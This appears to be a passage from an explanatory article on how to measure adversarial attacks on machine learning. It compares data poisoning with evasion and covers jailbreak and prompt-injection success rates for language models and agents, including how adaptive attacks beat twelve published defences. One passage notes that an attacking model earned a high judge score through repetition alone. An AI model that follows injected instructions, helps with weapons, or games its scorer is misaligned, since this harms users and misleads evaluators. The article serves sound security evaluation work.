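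Rounding pixels to black or white fails as a defense on photographs, which contain many intermediate values. If a value is just below the halfway mark, a tiny change can push it over, so that it rounds to white instead of black. *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) cites work that found the method ineffective on CIFAR-10. Even on MNIST, the robustness it provides can be undesirable. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows digits altered so that people read them as a different number. Rounding makes these images identical to the originals, so the model keeps its old answer.

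Other findings also fail to carry over from one dataset to another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) re-examined ten methods for detecting attacked images, and the one that worked best on MNIST was completely ineffective on CIFAR-10. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that networks trained on MNIST were significantly more robust than ones trained on CIFAR-10, across three network designs. In Le and Cao's tests, the correlation between a network's certified accuracy on one half of the images and on the other half was at least 0.966 for MNIST, but as low as 0.311 for images of Mars.

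Some results hold on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* found consistent trends on the two datasets, and Sharma and Chen's attack worked on both. In these examples, evidence of weakness or of how attacks behave carried over, while evidence that a defence works often did not. The sample is too small to establish a rule, but there is good reason to expect this pattern because MNIST is unusually easy. A defence can succeed there by exploiting the dataset's simplicity, so success is weaker evidence than failure. For defences claimed to be robust on both MNIST and a larger dataset, Athalye and colleagues tested only on the larger one.

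### Claims a small study can support

A small study can show that an attack works. The network in *Evasion Attacks* classified 98.63% of ordinary digits correctly, but PGD made it misclassify about two thirds of all test digits at a budget of 0.15. The flaws in the attack do not weaken this result, because every altered digit that the network misclassifies is a real failure. The result also supports the study's conclusion that high clean accuracy is no evidence of robustness.

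A small study can also refute a claim that a defence stops every attack within a stated budget. One counterexample is enough, and finding it does not require a large dataset or model. The attack must stay within the defence's stated limits. Carlini and colleagues note that an attack that succeeds outside those limits may reveal something useful but does not break the defence.

Replication is a third worthwhile aim, and researchers do too little of it. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing defences, only one re-evaluated earlier ones. Much of the effort goes into rebuilding other people's work, and they report that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long re-implementing defences as attacking them. Researchers who publish the code and trained model from a small study spare the next evaluator most of that effort.

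## Comparing poisoning with evasion

Khan and Abusaqer's logistic regression lost 7 points of accuracy when 20% of the MNIST training images had wrong labels. On the same dataset, Hummel and colleagues' small network lost 66 points under PGD at a budget of 0.15, but less than 5 points at a budget of 0.05. Evasion looks more damaging than poisoning at the larger budget and less damaging at the smaller one, so these figures can't establish which is the greater danger, and they couldn't even if both attacks had been tested on the same model.

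### Units, access and persistence

There is no common scale for comparing the share of the training data that a poisoning attack controls with the size of the change that an evasion attack makes to an input, so a researcher can make either attack look worse by choosing the budgets.

The attackers also need different access. *Witches' Brew* (2020), which introduced one of the targeted poisoning attacks described earlier, notes that an evasion attacker controls the test input but not the training data, while a targeted poisoner controls some training data but not the test input. Each can therefore carry out attacks that the other can't. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app. The attacker can't alter the app, so evasion won't work, but they may be able to slip samples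 into the detector's training data.

Suciu and colleagues describe poisoning and evasion attackers in the same four terms: what they know about the input features, what they know about the learning algorithm, which training examples they have, and which features they can change. This makes assumptions about access easier to compare, but it doesn't provide a common budget, because poisoning is still measured in poisoned examples and evasion in queries.

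Poisoning can also do longer-lasting damage than evasion. A successful evasion gets one altered input past a model, whereas a poisoned model can fail every later user until someone replaces it. One poisoned dataset can also spoil many models. For *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) bought expired web domains that had hosted images in ten public datasets, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

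There are exceptions in both directions. A spammer who finds one wording that passes a filter can send it many times, while a targeted poison may help with only one message. Poison can also wear off. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training.

### Both attacks on one detector

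*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, found only a few works that study poisoning and evasion together. A recent example is *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (October 2026), in which Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues trained a small quantum classifier to tell malicious network connections from ordinary ones. The classifier condenses 78 measurements of each connection into four numbers, which set the rotation angles of four quantum bits. Its output lies between −1 and 1, where the sign is the predicted class and the distance from zero is the margin.

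For the poisoning test, they relabelled some of the malicious training connections as harmless and retrained the detector. With 5% or 10% relabelled, it still caught all 284 malicious connections in the test set. With 15% (170 connections) relabelled, it missed 110 of the 284, or 38.7%.

The evasion test used FGSM against two detectors, changing each of the four numbers, which range from 0 to π, by up to ε. One detector had a clean accuracy of 92.2% and a typical margin of 0.54, and the other had a clean accuracy of 86.8% and a typical margin of only 0.07. The table shows how often FGSM and random noise of the same size got a malicious connection past each detector.

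| ε | Wide margin, FGSM | Wide margin, noise | Narrow margin, FGSM | Narrow margin, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.9% | 2.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53.3% | 11.6% |
| 0.20 | 5.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 17.3% |
| 0.50 | 71.7% | 3.5% | 91.1% | 26.7% |

Poisoning's 38.7% can look better or worse than evasion, depending on which cell of the table one sets beside it. The poisoned detectors were trained in the same way as the wide-margin one, so that is the closer match. Evasion does nothing to it at 0.05 and succeeds nearly twice as often as poisoning at 0.50. (The margin may not be the whole reason why the two detectors differ, because Ajmal and colleagues also trained them with different optimisation methods, and a follow-up experiment failed to separate the two explanations.)

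The attacks also used different amounts of information about the model. FGSM used its gradients, while the poisoner relabelled connections without knowing anything about it. Random noise, the natural evasion counterpart to blind relabelling, got past the wide-margin detector at most 3.5% of the time. By that comparison, poisoning is the stronger attack. A many-step evasion attack or a better choice of labels could change the ranking again.

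The FGSM attacker also had unusual access, since it altered numbers inside the detector rather than the traffic itself. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that real attackers can't see a deployed intrusion detector's gradients, and that such systems aren't built for outsiders to query. The poisoner needs unusual access too, because few outsiders can relabel 15% of a company's malicious samples.

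### Two success rates with different denominators

Ajmal and colleagues define the attack success rate differently for the two attacks. For poisoning, it is the share of all malicious test connections that the poisoned detector misses. For evasion, they count only connections that the detector caught before the attack.

The narrow-margin detector missed 15 of 60 malicious connections before anyone attacked it. The attack success rate of 48.9% at ε = 0.05 therefore means that the attack got 22 of the remaining 45 past the detector. Under the poisoning definition, which also counts the original 15 misses, the rate would be 37 of 60, or 61.7%, and it would be 25% even with no attack.

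The gap can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose a poor detector misses 400 of 1,000 malicious connections. An evasion attack gets another 60 through. A poisoning attack instead makes the detector miss 30 that it used to catch, in addition to the original 400.

| Measure | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Newly missed connections | 60 | 30 |
| Success rate among connections first caught | 60 of 600 = 10% | 30 of 600 = 5% |
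| Share of all malicious connections missed | 460 of 1,000 = 46% | 430 of 1,000 = 43% |

Evasion did twice as much damage. But a study that reported the first rate for evasion (10%) and the second for poisoning (43%) would make poisoning look more than four times as effective.

If m is the share missed before the attack and s the success rate among connections first caught, an evasion attack that starts from the unaltered inputs gives

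share of all malicious connections missed = m + (1 − m) × s.

The two rates nearly agree when m, the share of connections missed before the attack, is small. If m is 1%, a success rate of 10% corresponds to an overall miss rate of 10.9%. For poisoning, converting one rate to the other requires both the clean and poisoned models' predictions on the same inputs, because the poisoned model may catch some connections that the clean one missed.

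The same confusion can affect accuracy. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026), poisoned models had low accuracy on the Smarket dataset, but so did the clean model, so the low accuracy doesn't show that the models were especially vulnerable to poisoning.

### Why poisoning seemed to improve accuracy

Ajmal and colleagues trained the detector from five different starting points for each poisoning rate.

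| Malicious training connections relabelled | Mean clean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 8.0 points |
| 5% | 86.8% | 8.3 points |
| 10% | 90.2% | 8.8 points |
| 15% | 76.4% | 0.8 points |

Measured accuracy was 4.7 points higher when 10% of the malicious labels were poisoned, but this difference is smaller than its standard error of √(8.0² / 5 + 8.8² / 5) = 5.3 points.

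The means are so unstable because they depend mostly on how many runs got stuck. Without poisoning, the runs fell into two groups, one near 92% and one near 75%, with nothing in between. A mean of 85.5% is about what three good runs and two bad ones would give. Replacing one bad run with a good one would have raised the mean by 3.4 points without any change in the data.

At 15% poisoning, all five runs ended close to 76% accuracy, only slightly above the clean runs that got stuck. If two runs in five normally get stuck, all five would do so by chance about 1% of the time, so the poison probably had an effect. Lower poisoning rates may also have had a real effect. False alarms fell from 11.1% of harmless connections at 5% poisoning to 2.8% at 15%, as expected when a detector learns to call more traffic harmless. Five runs are too few to show whether this ever raises overall accuracy.

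### What a fair comparison needs

To compare poisoning with evasion fairly, an evaluator gives both attacks the same goal, such as getting malicious connections classified as harmless, and scores them on the same inputs with the same denominator. The evaluator also repeats the training with several random seeds and runs the evasion attack on every clean model, so that both results include the variation between training runs.

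A fair comparison also gives the poisoning and evasion attackers the same chance to tune their attacks. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) says that tests with randomly selected poisons can "drastically underestimate vulnerability". *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) shows that an optimised attacker can often do the same damage with far fewer flipped labels, especially when a dataset has many more examples than features. The detector study had 1,134 malicious training examples and only four features, so a tuned attacker might need fewer than the 170 labels reported there.

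Results at a single budget don't show sudden changes like the one between 10% and 15% poisoning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) recommends security evaluation curves, which plot a model's performance against the strength of the attack. The vertical axis should measure the attacker's objective. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation* cautions that this objective may still be improving when test accuracy stops falling.

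The choice of targets can change how much data an attacker must poison to succeed. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025), poisoning 0.1% of CIFAR-10 succeeded 70% of the time on the ten easiest targets. On the ten hardest, it took 1.5% to reach the same rate, and 5% raised it only to 72.5%. If an evaluator tested poisoning on easy targets and evasion on hard ones, the results would reflect the difference in targets rather than the relative strength of the attacks.

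Even good curves for poisoning and evasion have different horizontal axes if one shows poisoning rates and the other ε. Both could instead show the attacker's cost. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues argue for such cost-driven assessments in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024). After surveying 271 people who work with AI in industry, they concluded that researchers often give poisoners too much of the training data and evasion attackers too many queries. The results for low-cost attacks therefore matter most.

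### Estimating what an attack costs

Carlini and colleagues give the best estimate of what poisoning costs. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so whoever buys an expired domain decides which pictures later users download from it. For $60 a year, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million images. The next table shows the share of several datasets that an attacker could control for $1,000, and the number of images calculated from that share.

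| Dataset | Total images | Share for $1,000, at least | Images for $1,000, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 0.1 million | 0.61% | 600 |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 million | 0.01% | 232,000 |

For the same money, an attacker can poison a smaller share of the largest dataset than of any other, but hundreds of times more images than in the smallest. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, the largest datasets are the cheapest to attack.

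Carlini and colleagues also tested what such a purchase could achieve. They picked images in LAION-400M whose domains cost $1,000 in total, replaced 1,000 of them in a private copy of the dataset, and trained a model on that copy. The model gave the target image the attacker's chosen label 60% of the time. This result covers only one budget and one trained model.

Poisoning can require paying for computing as well as domains. *Pick Your Poison* estimates that selecting good poisons for one small benchmark takes about 76 hours on a graphics processor, or about $150 at an assumed $2 an hour. Labour and the risk of getting caught are harder to price. Some poisoning costs almost no money. Carlini and colleagues estimate that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot, if nobody blocked the editor.

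Attack prices also change when defenders react. Maintainers of six datasets now publish a digital fingerprint of each image, and a user who checks the fingerprints will discard any replacement. However, the check would also reject 1.8 million of the 2.9 million CC-3M images still online, because those files have changed since 2018. Even a harmless change such as resizing or re-encoding causes a mismatch. *TARE* (2026) argues that data filters should be judged by how much they raise the attacker's costs, and found no defence paper that reports this.

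For evasion, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, propose the formula

cost = all queries × basic cost + flagged queries × extra cost of being flagged.

A flagged query is one the system recognises as bad, which may get the attacker's account suspended. An attack called RayS needed a median of 328 queries, of which 244 were flagged, to find a change of 8/255 that fooled an ImageNet model. HopSkipJump, another attack, needed 3,591 queries, of which 1,789 were flagged.

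An attacker's best search method depends on how much worse a flagged query is for them than an unflagged one. Suppose an attacker wants to locate the border between flagged and accepted images to within one step in 1,000. Repeatedly halving the interval takes about 10 queries, about 5 of them flagged. Starting from an accepted image and moving one step at a time takes up to 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. The step-by-step search is better even in the worst case if a flagged query is more than about 250 times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) describes attacks that adapt to any such ratio.

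Debenedetti and colleagues say that the true prices are hard to estimate, and they recommend reporting both query counts so that others can insert their own prices. The uncertainty is large enough to change whether poisoning or evasion is cheaper. If each flagged query costs one cent and other queries are free, RayS costs $2.44 per image, and the $1,000 spent on domains would pay for about 410 evasions. If each flagged query instead requires a new $1 account, the same money pays for about four. The effect of poisoning may last for the life of the model, so if both attacks can achieve the same goal, poisoning becomes cheaper after about four to 410 uses, depending on the price of a flagged query.

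## Attack success rates for language models and agents

Accuracy suits an image classifier or an intrusion detector because each input has one right answer. A language model writes free text, and an agent built on one may also send emails, edit files or make purchases, so evaluators usually have no single correct answer to compare with the output. They report an attack success rate instead of accuracy.

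Most of this research concerns two attacks. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse, such as help with a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's request. Both are evasion attacks because they alter the input to a trained model.

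### What counts as a successful attack

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier gives a wrong answer and the change to the image stays within a set limit. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that language models have no clear equivalent of either condition, which makes their security harder to define, improve and measure.

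Image benchmarks limit how much an attacker can change an image, with the aim of keeping the right answer the same. In a jailbreak, a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the user typed, so there is no obvious reason to limit the input. Attackers can write prompts of any length and style, and can retrain the model if they have its weights. But some prompts still shouldn't count, such as one that asks the model to repeat a harmful text the user already has.

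Harm has no formal definition either. Rando and colleagues note that even people, unless they are experts, have trouble judging whether a model's instructions for building a bomb would work. A similar question arose in 2026, when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's model Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, the company replied that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

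The goal of a prompt injection is often clearer. If the attacker wants an agent to send an email, the evaluator can check whether it did. But building a realistic environment for the agent is expensive, so many studies simulate one and use another language model to judge the outcome.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may better resist the average attack, but say that worst-case security has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful text under attack. The title of their paper therefore overstates their argument.

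In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) want researchers to study simpler problems alongside realistic ones. A test could cover a single behaviour that is easy to recognise, such as using slurs. Or developers could train a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. An attack then succeeds if it extracts the key, so nobody has to judge whether the output is harmful.

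With an unlimited budget, an attack on an image classifier should reduce its accuracy to zero. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check doesn't work for chat models, since even unlimited automated attacks often fail against them. Hiding a key behind a known trigger would also restore something like this check, because the evaluator would know that a successful input exists, so any failure must come from the attack.

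Simple tests may not reflect real threats. Schwinn and colleagues concede that people, not automated attacks, discovered that simple rewording gets harmful requests past most leading models. Their tests seem better suited to comparing attack methods than models, because a model that reliably keeps a key secret might still give dangerous advice.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated 12 published defences for language models, as earlier studies had done for image classifiers. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but had mostly tested them with fixed lists of known attacks or general attack programs not adapted to the defence.

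They used four methods:

- A search program asked a language model to write new attacks, scored the results, and asked it to improve on a selection of earlier attempts.
- In reinforcement learning, the attacking model tried five times in a row, saw each response and score, and had its own parameters updated after many such sessions.
- A gradient attack, similar in spirit to PGD, chose the words to add to a prompt.
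- More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks. Seven of the defences work alongside any agent. For these, the third column shows results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the fourth shows results with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

| Defence | How it works | Success under adaptive attack | With GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
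| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the user's request | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% | 69% |
| RPO | Adds protective text to the prompt | 98% | – |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% | – |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% | – |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% | – |
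| Protect AI | Filters suspicious text | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | 90% | 56% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model repeating a secret | over 80% | – |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request | 89% | 71% |

(The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy at the task the attacker switched it to. MELON's rate reached 95% with another model, Llama 3.3 70B, when the attacker knew how the defence worked.)

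The search program attacked seven of the defences and MetaSecAlign on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated office and travel tasks. AgentDojo's own fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search program succeeded against the same undefended model on 75% of tasks. A new defence tested on GPT-5 Mini with the fixed attack would therefore have had a perfect result even if it had no effect.

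Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences add no robustness. This fits the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the search program beat every time when there was no defence. But with GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. The drop is large for a set of 80 tasks, although the program ran only once on each task and its results vary a lot between runs. PIGuard resisted attacks best with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

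The competition and the search program had 29 scenarios in common. Each scenario had at least one person who succeeded, while the program succeeded on 69% within 800 queries. This comparison favours people, because up to 500 of them tried each scenario and the program had one run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the program beat the other two. Automated search may also have improved since then, given the attack algorithms that coding agents wrote in *Claudini*.

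Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent plans its actions before reading any untrusted text, because an injection can't change such a plan and would have failed in most of their scenarios. These defences limit what an agent can do, so they don't suit every task. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn that defences which control an agent's actions from outside the model have also been tested mostly against fixed attacks.

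Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a defence that checks every action against a set of rules. It cut the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks on a small open model from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack, written with Progent in mind, succeeded 2.6% of the time. That lower rate is weak evidence for the defence. An attacker who knows about Progent could still use AgentDojo's attacks, so an adaptive attack that succeeds less often is probably a poor one. The researchers call the result one small data point and leave stronger attacks for later work.

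### How the number of attempts changes the score

A success rate per attempt says little about an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, lists the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. In its November 2026 reports, GPT-6.2 Astra has rates of 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones, and Gemini 4 Neon has rates of 5.7% and 6.2%. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 76% at a rate of 1.4% and more than 99% at a rate of 5.7%.

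Real attempts are not independent. Where researchers have measured repeated attacks, success has risen more slowly than the formula predicts:

| Model and setting | First attempt | Later attempts, if independent | Later attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompt injection | 4.7% | 38% after 10 | 33.6% after 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompt injection | 4.7% | 99% after 100 | 63.0% after 100 |
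| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | over 99% after 200 | 78.6% after 200 |

The Decoder reported the Opus 4.5 figures from a Gray Swan test, and VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's system card, the company's published safety report on the model. If attempts on Opus 4.6 were independent, an attacker's chance of at least one success would have reached 78.6% by the eighth attempt.

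Success levels off because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose a model answers each of 7 harmful requests 20% of the time and never answers another 93. The attacker's average success rate is 1.4% per attempt, but after 100 attempts at every request, the attacker has answers to only about seven. If an attacker repeats one method without learning anything, differences between targets can only lower the result from the 76% that the formula gives.

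Attack success also depends on the setting. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same attack failed all 200 times, even without any safeguards.

Attackers also differ in skill. In a public challenge that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's rules. If every message had that same chance of success, a person sending 100 messages would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, had any success. Some of the others probably gave up early, but the people who succeeded averaged 133 successes each, so skill or persistence made a difference.

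### Attackers that learn from earlier replies

An attacker who adapts can do better than the formula predicts. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) built a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker might try to make a coding assistant reveal a previous user's password, or make a reviewer accept a rejected paper. The attacker sees the replies to all its earlier attempts, while the defender starts each round with no memory of earlier rounds.

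Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro served as both attackers and defenders in a total of 945 contests. In the first round, attackers succeeded in 0% of contests against Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the fifteenth round, they had succeeded in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% of contests, respectively, and the rates were still rising.

This increase doesn't prove that the attackers learned, because 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance of success each have a 14% chance of at least one success. A separate experiment on three scenarios provides better evidence of learning. With the same limit of 15 attempts, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that could not see them failed in all 36.

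In another experiment, attackers succeeded in 57.4% of contests when the defender had no memory of earlier rounds and in 31.5% when it remembered them. Testing a defender without memory is still realistic wherever an attacker can start a new conversation for each attempt.

A model's score also depends on which model attacks it. Against Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 3 of 105 contests, while Opus 4.6 attacking itself succeeded in 15. An attacking model may refuse to write some attacks, which makes the defender look safer. Together, all three attackers found about twice as many different successful inputs as the best one alone, but in three times as many contests.

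Jain and colleagues also replayed the attacks from 62 successful contests. The same inputs worked again in 67.2% of trials on the original model, but in only 11.8% on a different model. An attack that worked once may therefore fail when repeated, and a fixed list of attacks collected on one model can make another model look much safer than it is.

### Errors in grading

Early studies decided whether an attack had succeeded by searching the output for set phrases. Most studies now use a language model as the judge, but Schwinn and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which such judges were often only slightly more accurate than guessing.

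Suppose that attacks really succeed at a rate r, and that the judge recognises a share s of the successes but also counts a share f of the failures as successes. The study will then report

measured rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f.

If a judge detects 95% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 2% of failed attacks as successes, a true attack success rate of 90% is measured as 85.7%, which is a tolerable error. A true rate of 1% is measured as 2.9%, and about two thirds of the recorded successes are mistakes. Judge error therefore matters most for the models and defences that look safest.

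The more attempts an attacker makes, the more likely the judge is to record a false success. If the judge wrongly counts 2% of failed attempts as successes and its mistakes are independent, it will record at least one success in 100 attempts about 87% of the time, even against a model that never fails. An attacker that optimises for the judge's score may also learn to cause such mistakes. When Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ, their attacking model learned to earn a high score through repetition alone, without getting round the defence. They checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none had exploited the scoring.

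Rando and colleagues describe how judges can overstate or understate an attack's success rate. Many judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing harmful. A defence can also look stronger than it is when it filters outputs in much the same way as the judge, because the judge often misses the same harmful answers that get past the filter.

Replacing the judge with fixed rules doesn't remove the problem. Jain and colleagues scored their contests by checking for specific outcomes, such as a password in the reply, then rescored the same transcripts with a broader rule that looked for protected text anywhere in the output. The table shows the number of successful attacks on each model, out of 315.

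| Scoring rule | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | 25 | 30 | 53 |
| Broader rule | 48 | 34 | 70 |

Opus 4.6 has the fewest failures under the main rule, and GPT-5.4 has the fewest under the broader rule, but the difference between the two models is small enough to be chance under both rules. Much of the change between rules comes from a scenario about a confidential assessment of a supplier, where none of the 45 contests counted as a success under the main rule and 24 did under the broader rule.

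Neither rule is clearly right. The main rule often ignores protected text near a refusal, so it misses cases in which a model reveals a secret while refusing to reveal it. The broader rule counts these cases, but it also counts a model repeating something the attacker had just told it. The totals also differ between versions of the work, since the percentages in the ICML conference abstract correspond to 121 successes in 945 contests, compared with 108 under the main rule in the full paper.

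### Comparing rates from different studies

Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 produced published prompt-injection success rates of 0.5%, 4.7% and 63.0%. The 4.7% and 63.0% are the rates after one and 100 attempts in the test described above. The 0.5% comes from a public competition, analysed by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models. That rate counts skilled and unskilled attempts equally. According to Gray Swan, an attack in the competition also had to hide the harmful action from the user to count as a success. The model is the same, so the gap between 0.5% and 4.7% reflects differences between the tests.

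Studies also differ in what they count as one attempt. Gray Swan's November challenge counts each message, Jain and colleagues count whole contests of up to 15 rounds, and Nasr and colleagues count tasks on which the search program may make 800 queries. This choice can turn a low rate into a high one. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou describes a competition in which attackers had a 100% success rate against 50 agents but broke a rule only once in every 25 chats.

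Comparing two success rates can be misleading even when both come from the same competition. Nasr and colleagues gave participants the same task with and without the PromptGuard filter. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the filter and 23.8% with it. The filter blocks suspicious text, so it probably didn't help the attackers. It is more likely that the two versions attracted different people, or that people had practised on one before trying the other. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure, so they warn that their results are not necessarily comparable across defences either.

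Comparisons are more reliable when one evaluator runs the same test on every model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses this approach and reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt-injection test included. Gray Swan's tracker compares 54 models on its tests for chemical and biological misuse. Its ranking still depends on the mix of attacks and requests, as Jain and colleagues' results show. In their larger follow-up tests, the password scenario succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3, while the paper-review scenario succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 and Opus 4.6 in none. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the mix favours one model.

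## How a model's score relates to the security of a deployed system

Robust accuracy measures a model on its own, but a real attacker faces a whole system and can use any method that works. The model may be one of several safeguards in that system. How well the score predicts the system's security depends on what attackers can submit, how often they can try, and what happens after they succeed.

### Small changes and real attackers

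Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most papers on defences study a game that no real attacker plays. In the standard game, the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only within a small budget. Real attackers have other constraints:

- Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to preserve the content, but viewers will put up with obvious cropping.
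- Someone whom a face recognition system bars from a guarded area can wear any disguise that doesn't make the guards suspicious.
- A spammer or malware author can write anything that delivers the advertisement or runs the malicious code.
- A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone with a fake face can show it anything at all.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that an attacker would have to fool with an undetectable change, and found no compelling example. Subtlety often helps, but an attacker who fails with a subtle change can try an obvious one.

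The usual defense of testing models on small changes, given by Carlini and colleagues, is that resisting such changes is a necessary first step, because a model that fails this test will almost certainly fail a realistic one. Researchers can also run this test, whereas nobody can list every message a spammer might write.

Accuracy under attack is fairly relevant to a spam filter's security, because if changing ten words gets a message past the filter, a spammer can make those changes. But spammers also put their text into images that they build from scratch, and a benchmark that limits attacks to ten changed words doesn't test those.

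The reply is weaker for a program that reads road signs. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some down. If a car can do that, perhaps by checking a map, a fragile sign reader may do little harm, and if it can't, even a robust reader won't help once the sign is on the ground. Hardening the reader could even make things worse by raising its error rate on ordinary signs. An increase from 1% to 2% would mean 10,000 more misread signs in every million.

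Gilmer and colleagues may underrate subtle attacks on road signs, though. People notice a fallen sign and repair it, while an inconspicuous sticker could cause errors for months. A car might also respond more dangerously to a stop sign it misclassifies as a speed limit sign than to one it fails to detect.

### Average and worst case

Robust accuracy is an average over test inputs, so its meaning depends on whether the attacker can choose the input. Suppose a content filter has 75% robust accuracy. A harasser who wants to post one particular photograph has about a 25% chance of getting it through, if the photograph is typical of the test set. A spammer who wants to get any advertisement through can prepare many. If k candidates are as varied as the test inputs, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.75ᵏ.

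| Robust accuracy | One fixed input | Best of 10 candidates | Best of 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 94.4% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |

To have a 95% chance of success, the spammer needs 11 candidates against a filter with 75% robust accuracy and 299 against one with 99%. That improvement is worth having if every candidate costs effort or risks detection. It is worth very little if the spammer has a copy of the filter and can test candidates in private. (Repeated attempts on a single target are a different case, and as the results for language models showed, success then rises more slowly than such a formula predicts.)

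### What attackers and companies do

Documented attacks tend to be simple. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues) covers ten months of phishing emails at five companies, all of which had got past every security layer before recipients spotted and reported them. To analyse the emails, the researchers had to build a tool that overcomes cloaking, in which a malicious page hides its content from automated scanners.

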